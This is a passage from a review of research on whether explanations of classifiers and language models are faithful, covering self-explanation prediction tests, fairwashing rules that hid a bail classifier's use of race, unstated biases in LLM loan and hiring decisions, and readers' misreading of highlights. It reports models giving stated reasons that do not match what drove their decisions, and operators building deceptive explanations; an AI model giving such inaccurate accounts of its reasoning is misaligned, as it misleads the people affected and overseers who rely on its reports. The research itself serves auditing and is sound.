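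The researchers then chose a second case from the same dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, it differed from the first in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Using existing records avoided the medically impossible patients that can result from changing features at random. Five other language models predicted the classifier's decision on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

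A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3 32B, predictors were right 71.18 per cent of the time without explanations and 81.44 per cent with them. The explanations therefore removed 10.26 of the 28.82 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of 36 per cent.

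All 18 models had gains, from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent when normalized. The gains remained when the researchers changed the predictors or reworded the classifier's instructions. The design also avoids the leak that probably helped GPT-3.5's readers. The predictors already knew the decision on the first case, so an explanation could not help just by revealing it.

Leaks of this kind can ruin a prediction test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, researchers hid the class names from AI predictors and found that a dummy explanation, which only named the class, beat every genuine method. When the predictors could see the class names, their predictions on film reviews matched the true sentiment nearly 100 per cent of the time, whatever explanation they had read.

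Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model can. They replaced its explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The replacement gave 88 to 95 per cent of the normalized gain, depending on the family. The model's own explanation added the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, an advantage that was statistically significant in all five families.

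They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed several factors, including low pay and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who had been there longer and had more education. All five predictors got the decision right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

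The effect seems real but small, and any competent explanation of the same answer would provide most of the benefit. Part of the benefit came from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting changes that didn't happen. Without explanations, they expected a different decision in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the decision stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The study didn't include people, who might have different habits.

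Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 per cent of cases for the best models and 15 per cent for the worst. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle carry on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

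The men died both times, and a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite. But the 6 to 15 per cent figure may overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand and so can include cases they would have got wrong anyway.

The average normalized gain also varied by subject: it was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. For the Qwen3 models, short explanations written for users helped more than the full reasoning, which was over five times as long. Hong and Roth had found the opposite with question answering, so neither format is reliably better.

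A free explanation also has to identify the cause, which is hard when the cause is odd. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in language models, mostly using prompts from real conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short piece of code would do. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in 1 of 30. The arithmetic was unchanged, so the names had caused the mistake.

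Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of cases not in the training material. Training them to write free-form explanations gave mixed results. A lender that uses a language model as its classifier might therefore learn more by asking it a narrow question, such as whether a 36-month term would change the decision, than by asking it to explain the refusal. The lender could also change the term and run the model again.

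### Testing the reasons that a model names

An operator reading a risk model's reasons may want to know which one to deal with first. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* doesn't answer this, because an explanation can improve predictions overall and still rank the wrong reason first. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the named reasons one by one.

One of their two tasks resembles scam detection. A language model rated messages to a chatbot from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical) and ranked the three risks that had most influenced its rating. The researchers built each of the 100 messages by adding three or four risky passages to an ordinary request. Each passage belonged to one of eight categories, such as personal information, profanity or an attempt to talk the chatbot out of its rules.

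They then edited the messages and requested a new rating three times for each edit. They calculated two scores for every risk:

necessity = ratings that changed when its passage was removed / valid ratings

sufficiency = ratings that stayed the same when only its passage remained / valid ratings

The ordinary request stayed in place throughout. The two scores can differ sharply. If a message contains two passages that would each result in a 5 alone, each is sufficient but not necessary.

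The stated order had an average correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency across eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models. A perfect order would score 1. An unnamed risk was more necessary than the weakest named one in 25.8 per cent of cases and more sufficient in 8.9 per cent.

These error rates look low partly because each message contained only three or four risks, so an explanation that named three left out at most one. In the researchers' other task, recommending a financial adviser based on 18 facts about a client, an unnamed fact scored higher than the weakest named one about 58 per cent of the time on either measure.

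The mistakes followed a pattern in which the models named attempts to talk the chatbot out of its rules more often than any other risk, even though openly harmful requests had more influence on the ratings. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may emphasize the risk that seems most critical. Someone who used the explanations to reduce false alarms would start with the wrong category.

The models were instructed to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with sufficiency. It left out a stronger risk in 25 per cent of messages with no reasoning, but in only 3 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. Its ordering of the named risks did not improve as steadily.

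The results depend on artificial messages, and a one-point change in the rating counted as much as a change from 5 to 1. They are compatible with the positive findings of Mayne and colleagues, because partly correct explanations can improve predictions and still be too unreliable to use as a ranked list of causes.

The evidence on loans is weaker. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models estimate the chance that American borrowers would repay their loans. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 loans, which took about 440 runs of the model per loan. They also asked each model whether each feature had a positive, negative or no effect.

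All three models answered that a high ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. But Gemma 2 9B's SHAP values became positive at high ratios, meaning that heavy debt raised its estimate of the chance of repayment. Its own account would have misled heavily indebted applicants about whether their debt helped or hurt them. GPT-4o mini made the same kind of mistake even though it was given the SHAP table, and Gemma had no table to check its expectations against.

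The paper's abstract states that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP values, but the paper compares the two in detail for only two features, and there it concludes that they "often align". The question about debt also didn't refer to any particular applicant, so the models could answer it from general knowledge of lending. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a model can describe a sensible rule while its scores sometimes follow a different one.

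### What a template can guarantee

Because its wording is fixed, a template always turns the same attribution into the same sentence, and it cannot mention a feature that doesn't exist or reverse a sign. A lender can have a lawyer review the template once and then use it in a million letters, much as lenders already do with standard refusal reasons.

This has a drawback if people don't like reading the result, because an applicant who gives up on a dull letter learns nothing from it. Readers rated GPT-3.5's paragraphs higher for both helpfulness and ease. But the prediction tests give little reason to think that fluent rewriting improves understanding. GPT-3.5's advantage on film reviews disappeared on news articles, and GPT-4o mini's rewrites helped an AI predictor very little. None of these studies tested whether people could predict a credit model better from a template or from a rewrite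 of the same SHAP values.

A template also doesn't determine which evidence goes into the slots. Hong and Roth used similar wording to report a whole sentence and a single word, and Llama's gain was 16.9 points with the sentence and −0.3 points with the word. In scam detection, a program could fill the slots with the ten largest attributions regardless of sign, as An and colleagues did for their evidence lists. It could then put words that counted against flagging the message into a sentence that begins "We flagged this message because of". That sentence would be false even though the words in its slots came from the attribution.

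Readers also have to work out what the sentence implies. Suppose the refused applicant's letter reads, "Your 48-month term added 0.20 to your risk and your low checking balance added 0.10." The applicant might subtract 0.10 from 0.55 and expect a risk of 0.45 if the balance no longer counted against them. But if the term and savings stay the same and the balance varies as it does among other applicants, the model's average score is 0.40, which is lower because the term and the balance have a joint effect and SHAP credited half of it to the term.

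With a limit of 0.50, the applicant would still correctly expect approval. With a limit of 0.42, they would expect another refusal and might not apply again. The template would have reported both numbers correctly.

The lender can do this calculation for the applicant by changing the term to 36 months, running the classifier again and reporting the result with a second template: "With a 36-month term and no other changes, we would have approved this loan." Someone still has to decide which change to test, and the sentence is true only while the lender keeps the same model and limit.

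## Bail rules that match every decision and hide the use of race

The tests in the last section measure how well an explanation helps someone predict a classifier's output. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed that an explanation can match almost every output and still hide what the classifier uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier that judged defendants partly by race and gender, described it with rules that mentioned neither, and asked law students whether they would trust the classifier. *Fairwashing* (2019) had already described explanations that make a model look fairer than it is, but Lakkaraju and Bastani were the first to test how readers respond to them.

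### The same outputs for different reasons

Their explanations cover the whole classifier instead of a single decision. Each is a set of if-then rules that serves as a simpler stand-in for the classifier. Researchers usually judge such a stand-in by its fidelity:

fidelity = cases in which the rules and the classifier give the same output / all cases

This is a weaker standard than faithfulness to the model, because it compares outputs and ignores how the classifier produced them.

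Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. They assume readers will trust a classifier if its explanation has high fidelity, includes the features they expect and leaves out the ones they object to. Such an explanation misleads readers if they would reject the classifier after seeing how it really works. Their proof uses two numerical features that are always equal, but an example with 100 invented defendants works the same way. The classifier labels defendants risky if they are Black, while the explanation says it labels them risky if they have missed a court date.

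| Race | Missed a court date | Defendants | Classifier's output | Output under the explanation's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | 40 | Risky | Risky |
| White | No | 60 | Not risky | Not risky |
| Black | No | 0 | Risky | Not risky |
| White | Yes | 0 | Not risky | Risky |

The explanation and the classifier give the same output for all 100 defendants, so fidelity is 100 per cent. They differ only in the last two rows, which contain no defendants. A Black defendant with a perfect attendance record would reveal the difference, because the explanation would predict release and the classifier would call that person risky.

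Features in real records seldom coincide so neatly. A second theorem therefore covers approximate matches. Call a model acceptable if it uses the features readers expect and none that they object to. There is always an acceptable explanation that disagrees with the classifier in at most this share of cases:

e + 2r + a

Here e is the disagreement of the best explanation that may use any feature, r is the disagreement between the original classifier and the best acceptable one, and a is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that acceptable classifier must itself be acceptable. If these are 1, 2 and 1 per cent, an innocent-looking explanation with at least 94 per cent fidelity exists. r counts twice because the proof goes from the original classifier to the acceptable one and back. r is small when someone can reconstruct race from the permitted features.

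### Building the classifier and the rules that hid it

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home until trial or must wait in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features and was labeled "risky" if the defendant had fled or committed a new crime.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which features a risk classifier should use. All had at least some familiarity with bail decisions, and 16 said they knew the process in depth. The students most often named race and gender as features to leave out, and previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court as relevant ones.

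The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two features the students most wanted. It was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants. One rule labelled an African American man "risky" if he did not pay rent. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time on defendants who were not in its training data.

To write the explanations, the researchers adapted a program that looks for readable rules that agree with a classifier's outputs. They banned chosen features from the rules and rewarded the program for including others. The most misleading of the three explanations left out race and gender and included both expected features. Although the classifier did not use failures to appear, one of this explanation's rules labeled a defendant charged with a felony as risky if they had previously failed to appear in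 court and had at least one earlier arrest.

### Forty-one law students

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and answered a yes-or-no question about whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

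| Rules shown | Race and gender included | Expected features included | Fidelity (per cent) | Would deploy the classifier (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | Yes | No | 100 | 9.1 |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9 | 10 |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3 | 70 |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2 | 88 |

The students who saw the most misleading explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its actual rules. That ratio is very imprecise. It is consistent with 8 of 9 students trusting the classifier in the first group and 1 of 11 in the second. With those counts, one more student trusting it in the second group would have halved the ratio to 4.9.

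The evidence that students trusted the classifier less when the rules showed race and gender is much stronger. If the other two groups had ten students each, as their percentages suggest, 2 of the 21 students who saw those features trusted the classifier, compared with 15 of the 19 who didn't see them. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The evidence that adding the expected features increased trust is weak, because trust rose only from 7 of 10 students to 8 of 9, a difference of about one person.

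The paper calls the participants domain experts, but they were still students. Judges who regularly set bail might have asked harder questions, or accepted familiar-looking rules more quickly.

### A purpose-built classifier and a yes-or-no question

Lakkaraju and Bastani designed both the classifier and its explanations around what the students had told them. The experiment therefore shows that a determined operator could hide the use of race, but it does not measure how often explanations written in good faith hide it.

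The study also leaves open how much the classifier relied on race. Removing race and gender from the rules lowered fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute this to other features that correlate with race, but it could also mean that race changed few of the outputs. They do not report how many defendants would have received a different output if their race alone had been different.

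A single yes-or-no question about deployment is a crude measure of trust, because what people say about a model can differ from how they use it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations lowered the trust people reported in a highly accurate classifier, yet people who saw a high-fidelity explanation accepted more of its predictions. A student who refused to deploy the bail classifier might still have followed its advice in court. Asking the students whether they believed the classifier used race would have measured their understanding more directly.

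Another objection is that a feature correlated with race may be a good reason for a decision. Someone who has missed court dates may well miss another, and if the classifier had used this fact, the explanation should have mentioned it. But the classifier did not use it, so the explanation misled the students by presenting a legitimate reason as the one that produced the output.

A stand-in model can also suggest that a classifier uses race when it doesn't, for the same reason that it can hide the use of race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age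 and criminal history.

Some people think classifiers should sometimes be allowed to use race or gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted gender as a factor in COMPAS because it made the score more accurate (Harvard Law Review, 2017). In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers point out that scores that leave out gender tend to overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. They found that most people initially opposed using race and gender in bail decisions, but support rose substantially after people read a short passage about how leaving these features out could harm Black and female defendants. Lawyers and computer scientists changed their minds about as much as the general public.

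Opinions also depend on whom the algorithm favours. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, described a bail algorithm that gave priority to groups that have historically faced discrimination. Participants from racial minorities rated it as highly as one that treated everyone equally, while those from the majority rated it as badly as one that favoured the privileged. This disagreement makes concealment more serious, because neither group can judge a classifier without knowing whether it uses race.

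### True statements that hide a bias

The misleading bail rules contained false reasons, but an explanation can hide a bias even if all its reasons are true. A refusal often has several correct explanations of the form "the outcome would have been different if", and the operator can choose among them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that this makes it easy to avoid mentioning sensitive attributes. An operator could do this with the African American man whom the bail classifier labelled risky because he did not pay rent. If no other rule applied to him, the operator could truthfully tell him that paying rent would have changed the outcome, and leave out that being white would have changed it too.

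The amount of information alone can have a similar effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people its predictions for eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the decision and a note on who had made the model. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's grades and the real exam results of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but almost none of it was about how the model worked.

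People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong. Nobody identified the whole rule, and only three people identified part of it. The model's accuracy of 93.7 per cent probably helped reassure them, although always predicting a pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

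Even an explanation that names the features a model used may not help readers notice its bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people judge loan applications with help from a model biased against women. In one version the model used gender directly, and in the other it marked applicants down for attending women's colleges. Charts of each feature's influence helped people notice the bias when gender was listed, but not when only the college was listed. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

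In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the model's prediction. Telling them about the bias, and which colleges were mostly for women, led them to approve more women. This undid the harm from the charts, but their decisions were no fairer than those of people who had received neither the charts nor the warning.

Language models used as classifiers can leave a factor out of their stated reasoning even when nobody designed them to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They produced pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, then checked whether the decisions shifted and whether the models gave that attribute as a reason. They counted an influence as unstated if it was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent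 of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable when it refused the loan and as acceptable when it approved it. All the unstated gender effects in the study favoured women, and all the unstated effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of these effects were between 2 and 5 percentage points, too small to notice from a single letter.

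### Searching for the missing feature

An auditor who has only the explanations will struggle to find effects like these. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), language models explained hiring decisions on matched résumés. The wording of the explanations generally varied more with the candidate's gender than with their race, and the differences by race were inconsistent.

The auditor could compare fidelity across groups if they had access to the classifier's outputs. The 98.2 per cent for the most misleading bail rules is an average, so if one group made up a tenth of the defendants, the rules could disagree with the classifier on 18 per cent of that group and match it for everyone else. But such a gap doesn't prove concealment. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that ordinary explanations also tend to have their lowest fidelity for minority groups, much as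 some of the refusal narratives misreported the attribution more often for some groups. High fidelity doesn't rule out concealment either, since *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that deceptive stand-ins still had high fidelity on new cases.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for another kind of deception. LIME and SHAP feed a classifier artificially altered cases, so an operator can build a classifier that discriminates on real cases but not on altered ones. The explanation then gives most weight to a harmless feature. The new test uses only real cases. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks first, finds the cases whose values for that feature are closest to the explained case's, and checks whether the classifier's outputs for them predict its output for the explained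 case.

For one credit classifier that favoured men, the test scored explanations that named gender 1.00 and those that named the harmless feature 0.68. It scored the correct explanation higher for all ten manipulated classifiers that Rawal and colleagues tried. Two older tests, which alter features and measure the change in output, were wrong half the time.

The harmless features in this experiment were poor substitutes for race and gender, which made the substitution easier to detect. Among the 100 invented defendants, however, missed court dates predict the classifier's output exactly as well as race does, so an explanation based on either feature would match the output equally well.

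Arcuschin and colleagues' method can tell them apart, because changing only a defendant's race creates a case for one of the table's empty rows. They tested the method by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalize certain attributes, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. But it can find only the attributes that someone thinks to test, and an edit meant to change one thing may change others. A classifier built to recognize artificial cases might also ignore race when it classifies the altered defendant.

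Lakkaraju and Bastani tried letting readers question the explanation. Six students who had not taken part in the main test could ask for different views of the bail classifier, including separate rules for each race. Only one of them trusted the classifier. With six people, this is at most a promising sign, and the approach works only if the system will show race to anyone who asks.

Rudin proposes making bail decisions with published rules that people can read. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Readers can see whether such rules use race, although they may still miss a feature that stands in for it.

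*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) disputes the need for this. On its datasets, predictions derived from explanations of a complex model were nearly as accurate as a readable model's predictions, so an operator could keep the complex model and lose little accuracy. But the comparison measures only predictive accuracy, and by that measure the rule about missed court dates explains the decisions as well as the rule about race does.

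## Faithful explanations that readers misread

The rules that hid the bail classifier's use of race misled law students by giving false reasons. A true explanation can also mislead readers, because they have to supply part of its meaning themselves. The refused applicant, for example, might assume that a 36-month loan would have succeeded. Readers also make assumptions about highlights, which colour the words that most affected a classifier's decision.

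### What shoppers look for in a fake review

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared two ways of explaining to online shoppers why a system had labelled a product review fake or genuine. Their benchmark was an existing detector that coloured the words of the review, using deeper colours for more influential words. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the classifier's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer until every word has a share.

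The researchers treat these highlights as faithful because of an earlier paper that several of them wrote. They did not test the highlights again, so the study's premise is weaker than it sounds. They think highlights fail here because fake and genuine reviews use many of the same words. The highlighted words may reflect real patterns in the training data that mean nothing to a shopper.

In interviews to find out what shoppers do look for, ten people judged real and fake reviews while thinking aloud. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated urging to buy and studio-quality photos. One took repeated words as a sign of real excitement but found too much optimism suspicious. All ten had university degrees, and nine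 were students or researchers.

Naveed and colleagues put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. The model had to decide whether a review was fake, name at least two or three cues, and explain what impression each gives a reader and how it affected the decision. A further prompt turned the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". One reviewer claimed to have used gym gloves for a couple of months, then admitted to not having used them yet, and ChatGPT's explanation pointed out the contradiction. Highlighting could have marked both statements but not shown that they conflict.

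The researchers then recruited 166 people online, who saw both explanations side by side for six reviews and spent at least two minutes on each. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (the highlights are much better) to 2 (the written text is much better).

| Quality compared | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
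| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The preference is far too large to be due to chance, and participants' comments support it. One participant could not work out "what is a reason between all that highlight", and another wanted a short note beside the coloured words explaining why they were relevant. A few people liked the highlights because they were quick to take in.

Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so the six scores are probably not separate findings, and participants may have given their overall preference several times. The highlights also had a disadvantage unrelated to attribution, because they appeared on a version of the review in lower case, without full stops, and with words broken across lines.

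The interviews' contribution is also unclear, because nobody rated texts that ChatGPT wrote without them. The final texts don't follow the interviewees very closely. For example, too much detail made interviewees suspicious, but all three explanations of genuine reviews gave concrete detail as a reason to believe the review.

The larger problem is that the two explanations were about different classifiers. The highlights came from the benchmark detector, while ChatGPT explained a label it had assigned. Naveed and colleagues state that their prompt did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Yet as part of the understandability score, they asked participants which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, and one participant praised the written text as an "in-depth explanation for the decision". Participants who thought they were learning how the system worked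 may have formed a false idea of it.

And no one asked participants what they thought the coloured words meant. The study gives good evidence that shoppers found the highlights unhelpful, but not that they misread them.

### How a true highlight can give a false reason

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how readers can misread faithful explanations from a system with two parts. A selector reads the whole text and passes a few words to a predictor, which chooses the label from those words alone. The system shows the selected words to the reader as a highlight. Researchers generally accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably received nothing else.

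Suppose the system has to label this film review as positive or negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It wrongly chooses negative. In its training data, "Iran" was a better sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also turns up in phrases such as "not disappointed". If the review had been about Hawaii, the system would have called it positive.

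The selector learned which words to highlight by imitating people, and people avoid naming a country as their reason for disliking a film. So although "Iran" has in effect decided the answer, the selector sends only "disappointed" to the predictor. In training, the selector sent that word alone only when the answer was already negative, so the predictor can rely on it completely and predicts negative.

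The highlight is accurate, since "disappointed" was the only input the predictor received. But a reader will probably conclude that the system made an understandable mistake about a mild complaint, when in fact it marked the film down for being about Iran.

Readers misread the highlight because they interpret it as if a person had marked the word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this habit of reading human purposes into behaviour "social attribution", a term from psychology. People mark a text to summarise it before they decide, or to point out the evidence for a decision they have already made. The highlight does neither, because the selector had already determined an answer when it picked the word, and the highlight leaves out the evidence for that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness isn't enough, and that a system must also work the way its readers will naturally assume.

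The film review is invented, but they found signs of hidden signals in three real systems of this kind. They trained another model to predict each system's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For news articles on four topics, where random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, its predictions were right 35 to 42 per cent of the time. A model given only simple counts from the highlighted text, such as the number of commas and capital letters, was right 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the same counts from the full articles.

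These results show that a highlight can carry information that no reader would think to look for. They don't prove that the predictors used position or punctuation, because the words that identify a sports report may come earlier than those that identify a business report.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to have the classifier decide from the whole text first, and then have a selector look for words that support the decision. The system shows those words only if the classifier reaches the same decision from them alone. A reader who takes the highlighted words as evidence for a decision already made would then be right.

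This check might not expose the problem with the film review. If "disappointed" alone is enough to produce a negative label, the highlight passes, and the reader still doesn't learn that "Iran" influenced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such a highlight need not include everything that influenced the decision, but readers may not realise this.

They also suggest explaining why the classifier chose one label rather than another. The system finds a part of the text that would have led to the other label, then looks for the smallest addition that brings back the actual decision. One classifier wrongly filed a story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology. Without the headline, it correctly labelled the story as business. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the mistake back. Readers learn much more from this than from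 a highlight of the most influential words.

### Long words, strong words and full stops

Jacovi and Goldberg based their account of readers on research into how people explain each other's behaviour, and did not test it on readers of highlights. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested the more basic question of whether people read the highlight colours correctly.

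Each of 50 crowdworkers saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words in different shades of red. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model". There was no model, and the researchers had assigned the shades at random. This let them estimate from about 7,500 ratings how a word's other properties affected its rating when the shade stayed the same.

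The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the colours as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise may be because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually during the experiment.

Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than milder ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants partly rated how much a word would matter to them, because that is easier to judge than how much it mattered to the model. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were unsure why it "would be important". That reasoning makes sense for a person judging the review, but a classifier may well have learned to use punctuation, and this participant would have discounted the only visible sign that it had.

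The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who rated highlights for a supposed fact-checking system. They then ran it with 60 English speakers and real attributions from a sentiment classifier. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Sentence length and the order of the sentences had significant effects in two studies, and the strength of a word's meaning did in one.

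How important a word seems to readers also depends on the words on either side. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, analysed ratings from 100 people who saw sentences from Wikipedia. When the words were shaded at random, a strongly coloured word could make the word after it seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". If the two words were unrelated, it made its neighbour seem less important. When the shades showed SHAP values from a fact-checking model, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead, sometimes raising and sometimes lowering its neighbour's apparent importance. A designer would therefore struggle to correct for these effects with a simple rule.

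Both studies report these effects on a statistical scale rather than in rating points, so it is hard to tell how often they would change which word a reader thinks mattered most. A scam warning that highlights "account" and "suspended" in the same shade may slightly mislead readers about the words' relative importance, but this seems a minor error compared with misunderstanding why the classifier made its decision.

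### Doctors who trust the wrong highlight

Experts' greater knowledge can make them more likely to misread an explanation. In the study of doctors and students described earlier, Han and colleagues told participants that every image classifier was 97 per cent accurate. The faithfulness scores beside the highlights were either very high or very low, and participants gave recommendations from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

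When the faithfulness score was high, doctors rated chest X-ray models 1.81 points higher on average if the highlight covered the right part of the lung. This is reasonable because a faithful highlight in the wrong place suggests that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. When the score was very low, the highlight showed almost nothing about the model, so its position should not have mattered, but it still made a difference of 1.11 points. One doctor wrote that seeing the heat maps was more important than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

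Han and colleagues conclude that people without medical knowledge did better because they "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness". But a high faithfulness score means only that the explanation accurately shows how the model reached its decision, and the model may have used the wrong evidence. Someone who recommends a model because of that score has misread it.

The evidence that laypeople did this is weak. With X-rays, a high score raised the students' ratings by only 0.32 points when the highlight was in the right place and 0.09 when it was in the wrong one. Across both tasks with lay participants, only one of four such comparisons was significant. That one is significant at 0.0014, the threshold required when correcting for 36 tests, but not at the 0.0001 stated in the paper.

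### A lawyer's verdict on extracted reasons

Lawyers reacted quite differently to the explanations in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, with an F1 score of 0.77. They used two methods to extract the passages behind its predictions. MaRC searches for short, connected passages that preserve the prediction on their own and weaken it when removed. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each case and keeps the combination whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

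One lawyer read the facts of ten cases in which the Court had found a violation and picked out the passages that supported this outcome. A second lawyer, who didn't know the cases, saw only the passages that the first lawyer and the two methods had picked. For each case, the second lawyer judged whether each set of passages supported a finding of violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

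| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the lawyer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice of words | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

The two middle columns measure faithfulness to the model, and higher scores are better. MaRC scored well, but ISR's passages preserved the prediction barely better than random passages did. Namazov and colleagues call the faithfulness scores strong, which is fair only for MaRC.

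The lawyer's main complaint was that the passages made no sense. From a case about a flat in Moscow, ISR extracted 25 fragments, such as "000 . 8 . on 28" and ". f . sold the". The lawyer called them "just random words". The human selections had fewer, longer passages that presented the events in order, and they still contained about a quarter fewer words and symbols than MaRC's.

One lawyer's view of ten cases is a small basis for a general conclusion, but an earlier round had a similar result. A team of lawyers voted on individual passages from five other cases and judged that only 13 of 159 from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported the outcome.

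Namazov and colleagues take the results to mean that the classifier's reasons differ substantially from those of lawyers. That may be true. All 25 fragments from the Moscow case contain a full stop, and many contain a paragraph number. If the classifier does react to these, the fragments accurately show how a bad classifier decides, and the lawyer was right to find no legal reason in them. But ISR scored so close to random on sufficiency that it may equally have missed what the classifier used. MaRC's failures are harder to attribute to the method.

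The lawyer did not misread the explanation in either case. Nobody will mistake broken fragments for a good reason, but the doctors' neatly placed highlights gained trust even with a faithfulness score near zero.

### Fitting the explanation to the reader

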